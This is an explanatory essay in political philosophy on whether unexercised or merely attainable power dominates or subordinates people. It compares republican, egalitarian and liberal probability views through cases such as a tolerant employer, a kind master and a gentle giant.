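# Unexercised power: whether the ability to influence others subordinates them before it is used

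## How does using power differ from having it and from being able to gain it?

Power over other people is an ability, so someone can have it without using it. Political philosophers disagree about how unused power affects the people subject to it. Some hold that it reduces their freedom as soon as someone has it. Others hold that the serious harm, which they see as a loss of equality, comes only when the power affects how people treat one another. A person may also lack power now but be able to gain it, for example by growing rich or winning office, and it is even less clear how that affects anyone.

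The modern debate goes back to Roman ideas about slavery. The Romans used *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on the will of a master, and they contrasted the slave with the *liber*, the free person, who could make a standard range of choices whatever others wished. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, bases his account of domination on that contrast in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). Pettit, Frank Lovett and others are known as republicans (unrelated to the political party), who understand freedom as the absence of domination. Their critic Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people's real complaint is about standing below somebody else in a social hierarchy.

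### The employer, the worker and Ann

One of Pettit's examples is an employer who has the power to fire an employee for speaking out for or against the government. Four versions of this example help distinguish using power from having it and from being able to gain it.

Suppose an employer dismisses a worker because he spoke out at election time. She is exercising power, which means she is using it to affect what he does or what happens to him.

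Now suppose she could dismiss him today, with no law, contract or union to stop her, but she lets him speak. She holds the power without using it. A person holds power when they could choose to use it now, whether or not they ever do.

Ann lives in the same town but has no power over the worker, as his employer or otherwise. She could, however, grow rich and buy the firm. Her power over him is attainable, meaning that she lacks it now but could gain it. The employer needs only to decide to use her power, while Ann would have to make a fortune and buy the firm before she could make the same decision.

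In the final case, Ann is absent, and it is merely possible that someone like her will one day appear. Nobody has the power, and nobody in particular is on the way to gaining it.

Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, measures the power an agent has over a collective decision by the largest difference that the agent's choice can make to the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose A, B and C vote by majority on a proposal, and an observer thinks B and C are each equally likely to vote either way, independently of each other. If A votes for the proposal, it fails only when B and C both vote against it, so it passes with probability 3/4. If A votes against it, it passes only when B and C both vote for it, so it passes with probability 1/4. A's power is the difference, 1/2, and she has it before she votes.

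By the same formula, the employer has a great deal of power over whether the worker keeps his job, because her decision almost always determines the outcome. Ann's power depends on what she can do now. If her options are to write the employer a letter or keep quiet, her choice hardly changes the worker's chances, and her power is close to zero. If "make a fortune, buy the firm, dismiss him" were a plan already open to her, she would have some power now. The formula doesn't specify which plans are open to a person, so it cannot by itself distinguish held power from attainable power.

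### What the main terms mean

To have power over someone is to be able to affect that person's choices or situation at will. The employer has power over the worker, but Ann does not. Having comparative power means having more power over third parties than another person has. If Ann made her fortune and bought a different firm with a hundred employees, she would have far more power in the town than the worker has, but still none over him. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) illustrates the difference with bondage and caste. A bondsman is under the power of a particular superior, whereas a member of a low caste may have no single superior and still have less power than each member of the higher caste.

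Interference, as Pettit defines it, means removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Destroying the bicycle by driving over it removes the option of riding it. Knifing the tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair. Telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents it. The employer who dismisses the worker for speaking replaces his option of speaking and keeping his job with speaking and losing it. Because a credible threat is also interference, an employer who puts up a notice that anyone who talks politics will be dismissed by Friday is already exercising power, even if she never dismisses anyone.

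Kolodny instead thinks that interference is either invading someone's body or property or leaving them with worse choices than they are entitled to. In his Car Wash case, a boss tells an employee to wash the boss's car or lose the job. Kolodny holds that the boss does not interfere, because the employee is not left with worse choices than the boss owes him. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, replies that this is an ordinary credible threat, much like a mugger's demand for money, since before the boss spoke the employee could keep his job without washing anything. Kolodny says that she misrepresents the example, but he does not elaborate. The boss's demand is an exercise of power in any ordinary sense, but whether it counts as interference depends on what one thinks employers owe their staff.

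Domination, in the republican sense, is being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the agent uses it. "Unchecked" is descriptive here. Republicans often say "arbitrary" instead, and Pettit warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference, which nobody controls, with a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to do something unjustified. Suppose a statute forbids dismissal for political speech and the courts reliably enforce it. The employer can still dismiss the worker, but no longer at will, so her domination of him in his choice of whether to speak about politics shrinks or disappears.

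Someone can be dominated in a particular choice without being a dominated person. Pettit's serious complaint is about domination in the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as speaking, associating, moving house or entering contracts. He says people have enough security in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference.

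Kolodny uses "subordination" and "inferiority" to mean standing below another individual in a social hierarchy. Wilson (2024), in a review of Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, says such hierarchies consist of inequalities of power, authority and "regard", which covers the respect, courtesy and willing service that some people get more of than others. Kolodny does not object to all inferiority. A pupil is below a teacher, but only in certain matters and for a time, and such limits make the inequality less objectionable or not objectionable at all.

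Kolodny's concept of subordination and Pettit's concept of domination differ over who can hold the superior position. For Kolodny, only natural individuals can be one another's superiors and inferiors, so the manager may subordinate the worker but the firm cannot. For Pettit, the manager can dominate the worker and so can the firm, because a collective body that makes and carries out plans can have the power to interfere.

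### Why unused power seems both to matter and not to matter

Most people will still call a slave unfree even if the master never gives an order, never punishes and never means to. Pettit reports that the Romans thought so too, however much latitude the master allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people still object to slaveholders and tyrants who promise to use their power gently; emancipation means ending that power. The worker with the tolerant employer is in a much milder version of the same position, because he says what he likes at election time only with her permission.

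If unused power counts as domination, however, it is hard to say which unused powers should be excluded. A very strong man could overpower most of his neighbours, a gifted talker could cheat gullible people out of their savings, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Matthew Kramer's "gentle giant", as Icardi retells the case, could interfere with a whole community but has no wish to, and goes to live on a nearby hill. If each of these people dominates everyone they could harm, then domination is everywhere, and it makes little sense to call it an injustice or to ask the state to end it. Philosophers call this problem "cheap domination", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia also describes the simplest solution, Marilyn Friedman's proposal that only actual or attempted arbitrary interference counts as domination. On that view the giant dominates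 no one, but neither does a tolerant employer or a master who never gives an order.

The examples mix two ways of counting too much. The strong man, the talker, the nurse and the giant can all act today, but Ann and the stranger who might someday appear cannot. Deciding that Ann's prospects do not count therefore doesn't settle whether the giant's power counts. Excluding his power requires a separate reason, such as police and courts that would stop or punish him.

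### Two claims to keep apart

"Possible power is not real power" can express either of two claims, and philosophers who accept one may reject the other.

Pettit explicitly accepts the first claim, that power someone could gain is not yet power over anyone. He writes that if an existing agent might gain the resources to dominate you, you are not yet dominated but might come to be, and this should worry you in proportion to how probable it is. To mark the difference, he contrasts what is possible for an existing agent with the mere possibility that such an agent might come to exist. Icardi finds the same view in Pettit's earlier work. In 1996 Pettit described the relevant capacity as one "ready to be exercised", and on this view an unemployed person facing a prospective employer is at risk of domination but not under it. The same is true of the worker in relation to Ann.

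Kolodny and Pettit agree that Ann has no power over the worker yet. Kolodny holds that one person cannot have greater power over another if the two do not interact at all. But he thinks that republicans, whom he calls "possibilists", cannot consistently say this about Ann, because he takes their theory to commit them to objecting to whatever might happen in some counterfactual world. Pettit thinks that this misreads him. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, whom Icardi follows, would say that the unemployed person already suffers domination, though through the structure of society and not because any future employer has power in advance.

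The second, stronger claim is that even power someone already holds does not subordinate anyone until it shapes the relationship. Kolodny defends a version of this. In Pettit's summary, subordination requires the stronger party to use the power or welcome having it, or the weaker party to submit to it, for instance by living in fear. Icardi's wording, that inferiority involves "only exercised asymmetries of power", is narrower, because Kolodny's conditions would also cover an employer who never dismisses anyone but enjoys being feared.

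Republicans reject the parallel claim about domination. In their view, the tolerant employer dominates the worker today even if he has never thought about his power over her. They can still accept what Kolodny says about subordination, and Pettit does not deny it. He treats domination and subordination as two different complaints, and objects to Kolodny's suggestion that republicans were concerned with inferiority all along and misdescribed it. Pettit and Kolodny then disagree about which complaint is more fundamental in cases such as slavery, where both are present and such cases alone cannot settle the question.

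Not all egalitarians side with Kolodny. Ingham shares his concern with social rank but holds that unequal arbitrary power can lower people's status however the powerful choose to use it. He does require that people know about the power and know that others know. In his example, a boy called Lucky Luke has secretly won the lottery and is ready to give his friends lots of money. While nobody knows of the win, his standing at school doesn't change. Nor does it change if he tells each schoolmate privately and swears them all to secrecy, because although each then has a reason to court him, each wrongly believes that the others see him as they did before. On this view, a tolerant employer whose power is common knowledge may already rank above the worker, even if she takes no pleasure in it and he refuses to grovel.

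People can also gain status before they gain power. Ingham describes adults who curry favour with a small child because he is heir to the throne. They do this partly because of the custom of the monarchy and partly because of what he will be able to give them once he is king, though he cannot give them anything yet. If people in the worker's town began to flatter Ann because of her prospects, they would already be deferring to her before she had the power to dismiss anyone.

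## When is someone able to influence others now?

Most theorists treat power as a capacity. A judge who can impose a life sentence has that power even in a year when she imposes none. The best-known challenge to this view came from American political scientists of the 1950s, led by Robert Dahl at Yale, who studied power by observing who got their way.

### Capacity, use and resources

Dahl was responding to two books that described the United States as run by small elites, C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite* and Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure*. Mills thought that whether powerful men made the big decisions mattered less than the fact that they held positions from which they could make them. Dahl complained that neither writer had examined specific cases (Lukes 2005, *Power*). He argued that to show that an elite rules, a researcher must identify a well-defined group, collect a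 fair sample of key decisions on which its preferences conflict with other people's, and find that the group regularly wins. He studied decisions about urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations in New Haven. Different people won on different issues, which he and his followers took as evidence against a single ruling elite.

Dahl defined power as a capacity. In his definition, A has power over B to the extent that A *can* get B to do what B would not otherwise do. But his method measured only the times people used their power. Lukes, a sociologist at New York University, credits Dahl with bringing precision to the subject but thinks he confused having power with exercising it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had found the same mistake in David Hume, and Lukes and the political theorist Peter Morriss call it the "exercise fallacy". If townspeople fear a mill owner so much that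 nobody ever proposes to tax the mill, she has no contested decisions to win, and a researcher who counts victories will conclude that she has no power.

The "vehicle fallacy" is the mistake of equating power with the resources people use to exercise it, such as money, status or weapons. Lukes gives the example of the United States, which had military superiority in Vietnam and postwar Iraq but not the power one might infer from it. The political scientist Keith Dowding argues in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) that this is not always a fallacy, because resources can measure power if we measure them relative to what other people have. A million pounds will win an auction against bidders with half a million each, but not against bidders with ten million. This is a good defence of using wealth as a measure, but it also implies that we cannot tell what someone can do with her fortune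 from its size alone.

Morriss begins his case for treating power as a capacity with three reasons people ask who has it. A record of past victories is not fully adequate for any of them. People want to find those who could help or harm them, and it is too late to learn that a neighbour is dangerous after he has acted. They also want to assign responsibility, and someone who could not have prevented a disaster has an excuse that a bystander who could have prevented it lacks. Finally, they want to judge societies by how far their members can meet their own needs and how far some are at the mercy of others.

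Some social scientists reply that a capacity explains nothing. Saying that people obeyed a ruler because he had power is like Molière's doctor saying that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power". That is a fair warning to historians who want to know why people obeyed. But a worker deciding whether to speak out needs to know what his employer could do to him, which is a fact about her capacity.

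### What present ability requires

If power is a capacity, we need to know when someone has it. On the simplest account, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls this the conditional analysis and gives counterexamples in both directions.

Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose to, so he is not able to take one. Conversely, a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses presumably had the ability to hole it, although it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried. The philosopher Romy Jaster deals with cases like the golfer's by asking how often a person succeeds across the relevant situations in which she intends to do the thing. By that standard,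 the golfer is able to hole the putt, but a hopeless darts player who once hits the bullseye is not able to hit it.

Lehrer's example matters for unused power because it separates being unable from being unwilling. A ruler who dislikes cruelty can still order a flogging. If a phobia made it impossible for him even to form the intention, he would arguably lack the power, at least while the phobia lasted. Kindness alone does not remove the power, so the gentle giant on the hill still counts as able to hurt his neighbours.

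A person may also have a skill but no chance to use it. A trained pianist with no piano has the *general* ability to play a sonata, but not the *specific* ability, because she cannot play one where she is. Similarly, an experienced blackmailer knows how to apply pressure, but cannot do so if he knows nobody's secrets.

Morriss draws a similar distinction in confusing terms. "Ableness" is his word for what a person can do in the actual conditions, and "ability" is his word for what she can do across a range of standard conditions. The pianist therefore has the ability to play but not the ableness. A member of parliament with no allies may have the ableness to decide a bill's fate today because the other members are evenly split, but lack the ability because she could not do so in most parliaments. Lukes accepts the distinction but prefers the names "context-bound" and "context-transcending"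 ability. Held power requires ableness, so the blackmailer without secrets holds no power over anyone, while the lone member does hold power over this bill.

Other people can do something only after long preparation. Someone who could learn Russian in three years cannot speak it today. The conditional analysis blurs the difference between being able to learn Russian and being able to speak it, because it doesn't limit what counts as trying. She would fail if trying means opening her mouth to speak, but she would succeed if it includes three years of lessons.

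One remedy is to specify both when someone has the ability and when the outcome would occur. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, defines power over an outcome as the extent to which an agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs, and he adds that the agent may have the power before the outcome occurs. The beginner then has some power today over whether she speaks Russian in three years, but none over whether she speaks it this afternoon. Gilabert calls the power to change one's circumstances, including what one will be able to do in future, "dynamic power". Someone can have this power without yet having any influence over anyone.

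Ability can also depend on knowledge. Suppose a burglar faces a safe containing letters she could use to blackmail a minister. The lock takes three numbers from 0 to 99, so there are a million combinations. She can physically dial any of them but does not know which is right. Mandelkern and colleagues refine the conditional analysis so that a person is able to do something if there is some "practically available" action such that, if she tries to do *that*, she does the thing. Dialling the right three numbers seems to be such an action, which would make her able to open the safe. But each time she tries to open it, she has a one in a million chance of succeeding.

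Kenny's example of a pack of cards has the same structure. When asked, he can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but he cannot pick a red one on request, although plenty are within reach. He and the burglar both lack control over the result. On Gilabert's definition, the burglar has almost no power over whether the safe opens, and so none yet over the minister. If someone told her the combination, her power would increase at once, though her fingers and the lock would be the same. Pettit likewise holds that people have a dominating power only if they know of it.

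### How much preparation is too much?

Learning Russian is clearly preparation, while someone who knows a safe's combination can clearly open it now. But almost every use of power takes some steps. A gunman has to draw and aim, and a buyer has to write a cheque and hand it over. David Lewis suggested that a person can do something if there is a basic action, such as moving a finger, that would constitute doing it, and no obstacle to that action. This works for a gun that is already aimed. If the gun is in a holster, no single movement of a finger would shoot anybody, but it would be odd to say that the gunman has no power over the people in the room until he draws.

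To compare possible dividing lines, suppose four people each want to force a shopkeeper out of his shop. One has a loaded gun in her coat. The other three each hold a contract that lets them buy the building at a fixed price whenever they have the money, and the lease allows a new owner to evict the shopkeeper on a month's notice. The first of the three has the money in her bank account and needs only to write a cheque. The second has applied for a loan that the bank has not yet granted. The third has a ten-year plan to build a business and earn the money.

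| | Loaded gun | Cheque | Loan not yet granted | Ten-year business plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps left** | A few | A few | A few more | Thousands |
| **Time** | Seconds | About a month, nearly all of it notice | A few weeks longer | Over ten years |
| **Cost** | Risk of prison | The price | The price and interest | Capital and ten years' work |
| **Luck and others' cooperation** | Very little | Routine payment by the bank | The bank may refuse | Customers, staff and lenders |
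| **Can others respond in time?** | Hardly | They get warning but cannot stop it | The bank can stop it | Many people can, for years |
| **Likely verdict** | Held | Held | Attainable, perhaps soon | Attainable |

Counting steps is the least useful of these tests. Writing a cheque is one action or a dozen, depending on how finely we describe it. An official who must fill in forty pages of forms to deport someone has as much power to do so as one who needs one signature, provided that nothing can go wrong with the forms.

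Time matters more. Someone can have power now even if her action would take effect later, but not if she must wait before she can act at all. The buyer with the cheque must wait a month for the shopkeeper to leave, but this doesn't reduce her power, because she can send the notice as soon as she owns the building and then do nothing more. An heiress who is certain to receive a fortune on her twenty-fifth birthday, in two years' time, and cannot spend or pledge any of it before then, does not yet have the power it will give her, even though she needs no luck and has no steps to take.

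People are usually less likely to use a power when they would lose a lot by using it, but they still have it. An employer who would lose her best worker by dismissing him can still dismiss him. Lukes reports the view that a person's power declines as they have to give up more to use it. This makes sense as a claim about how much power someone has, but not about whether they have any. A buyer who would have to spend her last penny on a shop can still buy it, whereas a buyer who is a hundred pounds short cannot, even if the purchase would hurt her less.

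Almost all social power depends on what other people do. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, points out that you can lift a boulder only if nobody is disposed to stop you, for example because of property rules. Cashing a cheque and getting a loan both depend on a bank's cooperation, but of different kinds. The bank will pay the cheque regardless of what the cashier thinks of the customer, while a loan officer may refuse the loan. Dowding's definition of power captures this difference. He asks how likely an agent is to get what she wants, if she acts, across situations that are just like the actual one except that other people have different preferences. The woman with the cheque succeeds in nearly all of these situations, while the loan applicant succeeds only in those where the bank likes her proposal.

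A person who depends on willing partners can still have some power. In one of Abizadeh's examples, three assassins push a car over a cliff with a victim tied up in the boot. Any two of them are strong enough to do it, but none could do it alone. Abizadeh uses the case against Dahl's definition, because the car would have gone over the cliff whether or not any particular man had pushed. Yet each man plays a part in the killing and has some power to bring it about together with the others, though not unilaterally. Similarly, the loan applicant can evict the shopkeeper together with the bank, but not alone.

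The last test is whether others can respond in the interval. This may be what matters most for the shopkeeper. During a ten-year business plan, he could buy the building himself, move, or join other tenants in campaigning for a law against eviction without cause. The month's notice warns him but gives him no way to stay. People need some means of stopping what is coming, not just time and warning. But this test can lead us to confuse lacking a power with being subject to a check on it. If a court would block the eviction, the owner is under control in a way that republicans care about, even though she may have the money, the contract and everything else she needs to try.

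The most defensible criterion combines several of these considerations. A person has power over an outcome now if she can now do something, and knows how to do it, that would bring the outcome about before others could prevent it and without further consent that they might well refuse. By this criterion, someone who only has to write a cheque has power now, while someone whose business plan still needs a loan does not. Some cases are borderline. If the bank approves 99 per cent of applications like hers, the woman waiting for a loan is very close to having the money. Gilabert treats power as a matter of degree, which seems right here, because a small difference in how likely the bank is to agree should not make a large difference to what we say about the applicant.

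The line also helps us decide which plans to count as open to someone when we measure how much difference her choices can make. "Write a cheque and give notice" counts. "Make a fortune and buy the building" is a plan she can begin today, but whether she can finish it depends on many choices that other people have yet to make.

### Power and luck

Some people get what they want without acting, and theorists disagree about whether that is power. Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, thought it was often luck. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses an article in which he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try.

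Suppose a council will build a bypass with probability 0.8 if Rosa does nothing, and 0.85 if she lobbies for it. It will keep a library open with probability 0.2 if Omar does nothing, and 0.6 if he campaigns. Rosa's luck is 0.8 and her decisiveness is 0.05, while Omar's luck is 0.2 and his decisiveness is 0.4. Rosa is more likely to get her way, but Omar's efforts make more difference. This doesn't settle which of them has more power, because Omar may matter only when the council happens to be divided. For Barry, a person has more power if she would be decisive in a wider range of unfavourable circumstances, and so could overcome more opposition. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

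Dowding extends the idea to systematic luck. He argues that capitalists often get favourable policies because of how capitalist democracies work, without having to intervene. They may also have power, but we find that out only when somebody challenges their interests and we see whether they can respond. Lukes and Haglund object that winning a lottery once may be luck, but chance is a poor explanation when a group's interests match political outcomes year after year. Capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their business, since governments that frighten off investment lose elections. How much they can constrain politicians varies with a country's institutions, as a comparison with Scandinavia suggests, so it results from political choices.

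### Getting one's way without acting

Abizadeh develops the same objection into a theory. In a 1988 review of Morriss's book, *The Uses of 'Power'*, Barry had warned against confusing people who exercise power with the "passive beneficiaries" of what others do. Abizadeh agrees that benefiting is not enough for power, but he thinks that some people have power precisely because they do not need to act. His account centres on the capacity to obtain what one might want. He therefore asks whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it, a condition he calls the welcome test. A person may have this capacity and hate having it. John Stuart Mill deplored the legal power that Victorian marriage gave him over his wife, but he could not get rid of it without a change in the law.

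In Abizadeh's terms, someone has "elicitory" power whenever outcomes systematically follow what she wants. He calls this power structural when she has it because of her position in a social structure. Ordinary power, which he calls "agential", also requires that she bring about the outcome through her intentional actions, and that she act partly because she favours it.

Abizadeh's main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes. They learn that a police officer is building a case against him and kill the officer without telling him. The godfather has done nothing, but his henchmen would try to bring about whatever he came to want. Abizadeh answers the objection that the godfather is really relying on his ability to punish them by arguing that they would behave the same way if they only believed he could. He also gives two other cases. A figurehead may be unable to punish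 anyone, but his men serve him because rival gangs would destroy them all if he fell. A bedridden old godfather may have neither rivals nor any means of revenge, but his followers can no longer imagine doing anything except serving him.

To distinguish power from mere benefit, Abizadeh asks what would happen if someone's preferences changed. Someone who lives beside a reliable water system gets clean water every day, but the pipes would still carry water if she came to prefer kombucha, so she benefits without having power over the supply. If a neighbour waters her garden to win her favour, and would stop if she disliked it, she has elicited the watering.

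The argument is weaker where the person's preferences have no effect on anybody. Abizadeh describes a small businessman whose family commitments prevent him from moving away. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other small businesses would leave if it raised them. Abizadeh thinks the man still has power, because if business came to need an educated workforce, he and the others would all prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise them. But if he alone came to want higher taxes, they would stay low. Barry describes him as lucky that others with more influence want the same things, which seems at least as good a description.

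The godfather is a much better case, but including it requires a small change to the idea of held power. People can hold power that they could use by choosing to act, but they can also hold power that takes effect as soon as others know or guess what they want. This second kind can come from a person's prospects. The young heir to the throne already has it over any adults who bring him what they think he would like, although his royal power is only attainable. Ann has no such power over the worker as long as nobody in the town adjusts to what she wants.

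## Why might power dominate people even if it is never used?

Republicans usually begin with slavery, because almost everyone agrees that a slave is unfree. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, uses this agreement to test definitions of domination. A definition must capture the main features of slavery or give compelling reasons to change our minds about slavery. Some slaves escape interference because their owners are kind or lazy. If these slaves are still unfree, something other than interference must explain why.

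### The argument from the kind master

The republican explanation runs as follows:

1. A master lets his slave travel, work and speak as he likes.
2. The master could stop him at any time, and nothing except the master's own wishes prevents this.
3. So the slave can do as he likes only while the master is willing to let him. He acts by the master's leave.
4. Anyone who acts only by another person's leave is subject to that person's will, even when the two of them want the same thing.
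5. A free person is not subject to another person's will in this way.
6. So the slave is unfree, although nobody interferes with him.

The first three steps only describe the slave's situation, so most of the disagreement is about the fourth and fifth. A sceptic might say that the slave follows his own will, since he has walked to market every week for twenty years because he wanted to. Republicans answer that the master's will was just as necessary, because the walks would have ended if the master had changed his mind. They would also have ended if the bridge on the road had collapsed, but depending on a bridge is not domination, because a complaint of domination is about another person who could have decided differently.

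Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, make the same argument about marriage in nineteenth-century Britain and America. Husbands had wide discretion to use or threaten violence against their wives, and employers who refused to hire women made them more dependent on marriage. The wife of a kind husband may have been better off than the wife of a cruel one, but she too could do as she liked only as long as he stayed kind.

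### What republicans count as domination

For republicans, domination is subjection to an unchecked power to interfere. Lovett and Pettit hold that any check must be robust. It must keep protecting a person even if she changes her mind about what to do, or the powerful person changes his mind about what she should do. The kind master's slave has no such protection, because only the master's current wishes keep him safe.

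Republicans disagree about who must control power. Some say the person subject to it must do so herself, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by her allies or well-designed laws. They agree that self-restraint by the powerful is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett denies that it even reduces domination. Pettit makes an exception for a psychological obstacle as disabling as a deep-seated neurosis, like the aversion in Lehrer's example of the sugar balls.

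Blunt, drawing on Pettit and Lovett, adds that the two people must be in a social relationship, that one must have more power than the other, and that the weaker must depend on the relationship because leaving it would do them too much harm. On this version, an employer who can dismiss a worker at will does not dominate the worker if the worker could immediately get an equally good job. The requirement of unequal power is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally fast gunslingers in a state of nature and argues that they dominate each other because either could kill the other at any moment.

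Pettit's serious complaint is about the basic liberties, which he says must be choices that everybody can make at the same time. That includes freedom to speak but rules out freedom to be the only speaker. He also says citizens must be equally secure in these choices, and quotes Cicero's remark that liberty is not liberty unless it is equal throughout.

Pettit's standard for security is that people can look one another in the eye, which republicans call the "eyeball test". People pass if they have no reason for fear or deference that comes from another person's power to interfere, however they feel. A timid citizen passes even if she fears a neighbour who cannot hurt her, while a slave who bravely defies his master still fails. Someone who defers to a celebrity in the hope of friendship also passes. Protection doesn't have to be complete or come from the law. Pettit thinks that people may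 need no protection against trivial penalties, and that the prospect of being shunned may be enough to stop a rich man from using some of his powers over his neighbours.

### The probability view

The liberal philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that someone's power reduces your freedom in proportion to how likely they are to stop you if you try to act. With this view, they think they can explain what is wrong with the slave's position without claiming that power makes people unfree no matter how unlikely it is to be used.

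In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) uses a strict definition of unfreedom, on which you are unfree to do something only if other people make it impossible. He measures overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person, so a threat can reduce it even though the victim can always defy the threat. When a bandit says "Your money or your life", his victim can keep her money or walk away, but she cannot do both. Someone who can choose only one of three actions has three options, while someone who can combine them freely has seven, because she can do any one, any two, or all three.

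He then weights each combination by the probability that somebody would prevent it if the person attempted it. As Carter points out, it would be very odd to call two people equally free if one has a 99 per cent chance of being prevented from doing something and the other has a 1 per cent chance. The sum of these probabilities is the person's "expected preclusion", and the higher it is, the less free she is.

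On Carter's view, power can make someone less free without any threat. If a master would lock up his slave for insulting him, the slave is less free even if the master has never said so. If the master threatens to do it but is bluffing, he may get obedience without reducing the slave's overall freedom. Carter distinguishes being free to act from acting freely, so he can say that the slave was free to disobey but obeyed unfreely, out of fear.

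Counting combinations of actions also helps explain how deference makes people less free. Republicans have complained that liberals overlook people who avoid interference by flattering the powerful or taking care never to displease them. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, reply that these people are less free on the liberal view too. Someone who has to flatter her boss has fewer combinations of actions open to her, because she can do many things only if she also flatters her boss.

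In Kramer's example of a gentle giant who lives alone on a hill, the villagers can do what they like without humouring him, and the chance that he will stop them is close to zero. On the probability view, they are therefore almost exactly as free as they would be without him. Republicans have to say that he dominates them unless something besides his good nature would stop him from interfering.

It is harder to accept that the giant dominates people than that the kind master dominates his slave. The master could free the slave and chooses not to, and some of our objection to him may be to that choice. The giant cannot help being strong, and he has done what he can to keep out of people's way.

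### Two masters and a farmer

Suppose two slaves, one with a mild master and one with a harsh master, each want to walk to market. Each can either flatter his master beforehand or speak to him frankly. The mild master stops his slave 1 per cent of the time, whatever the slave has said. The harsh master stops his slave 60 per cent of the time if the slave has spoken frankly, but only 1 per cent if the slave has flattered him. Neither master minds what his slave says on days when the slave stays at home. The table gives each slave's chance of succeeding if he tries to combine flattery or frankness with going to market or staying at home.

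| | Mild master | Harsh master |
|---|---|---|
| **Flatter and stay at home** | 100% | 100% |
| **Speak frankly and stay at home** | 100% | 100% |
| **Flatter and go to market** | 99% | 99% |
| **Speak frankly and go to market** | 99% | 40% |

On the probability view, the harsh master's slave is much less free than the mild master's slave. Counting only their journeys would miss this difference if the harsh master's slave always flatters his master, because both slaves would then get to market 99 per cent of the time. Adding up the chances of being stopped gives an expected preclusion of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for the mild master's slave and 0.01 + 0.60 = 0.61 for the harsh master's slave. On this view, the mild master's slave is, as far as these options go, almost as free as someone with no master.

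Republicans conclude that both masters dominate their slaves equally in this choice, because each could stop the journey whenever he liked. The harsh master's slave has a worse life and more to fear, but the mild master's slave also goes to market only with permission.

Carter and Shnayderman argue that if the mere possibility of interference already makes a slave unfree, actual interference cannot take away any more freedom, so the slave of a cruel master is no less free than the slave of a kind one. They find this implausible. They say that Pettit has acknowledged the problem and tried to avoid it by distinguishing what compromises freedom from what merely conditions it, but they think this distinction contradicts his claim that domination as such makes people unfree. Republicans can still say that the cruel master's slave is worse off, but then they have to explain much of what is bad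 about cruelty by something other than lost freedom.

Comparing the mild master's slave with a free farmer who walks to the same market helps show what republicans are measuring. The farmer has a hostile neighbour who would like to stop him on half of all market days, but the law protects the farmer so well that the neighbour would succeed on only 2 per cent of those days. The farmer's chance of being stopped is therefore 1% (50% × 2%). The mild master wants to stop his slave on only 1 per cent of market days, but he always succeeds, so the slave's chance of being stopped is also 1% (1% × 100%).

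On the probability view, the farmer and the slave are equally free to walk to market. Republicans care instead about the chance that the other person would succeed if he wanted to interfere. That chance is 2 per cent for the neighbour and 100 per cent for the master. Lovett and Pettit deny that they neglect probability. They want interference to be as improbable as possible if a powerful person turns hostile, however unlikely he is to do so.

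### Is the power itself a reason for complaint?

In reply to critics who say that republicans object to mere possibilities, Pettit argues that people under someone's power have two reasons for concern. The first is that they may suffer interference, which should worry them more the more probable it is. The second is the power itself, which remains a reason for concern however improbable interference becomes. The probability view recognises only the first reason. According to Goldwater, Pettit thinks that slavery necessarily makes people unfree, while Carter and Kramer think that how far it does so is an empirical question.

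Carter and Shnayderman answer that in any realistic case the slave will be much less free than other people, because even small risks of interference add up. If the mild master's slave goes to market every week, with an independent 1 per cent risk of being stopped each time, he has about a 41 per cent chance of being stopped at least once in a year. His master might also sell him, or die and leave him to somebody worse. A slave would be virtually as free as anyone else only if his master were extremely unlikely ever to interfere with him, sell him, give him away, or die without arranging for his freedom, which Carter and Shnayderman think is wildly unrealistic. They add that liberals see no reason to call someone unfree if he has so little to fear.

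An unrealistic case can still be useful, because it may separate things that normally occur together, such as power and danger. But we have reason to distrust our intuitions about it. Our conviction that slaves are unfree comes from real slavery, and we may go on imagining the danger even after someone tells us there is none.

The farmer is a better test, because we don't have to imagine a perfect master. His risk of being stopped is the same as the slave's, yet the slave seems worse off. The probability view can explain part of this, because a change in the master's mood would threaten everything the slave does, whereas the neighbour threatens only a journey to market. We can remove that difference by supposing that the neighbour would like to interfere with everything the farmer does, while the farmer's risk of being stopped stays at 1 per cent each time. The main remaining difference is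 that the farmer has the law on his side and the slave does not. Republicans think this makes the farmer freer. Liberals think legal protection increases freedom only by making interference less likely, and the 1 per cent already includes that effect.

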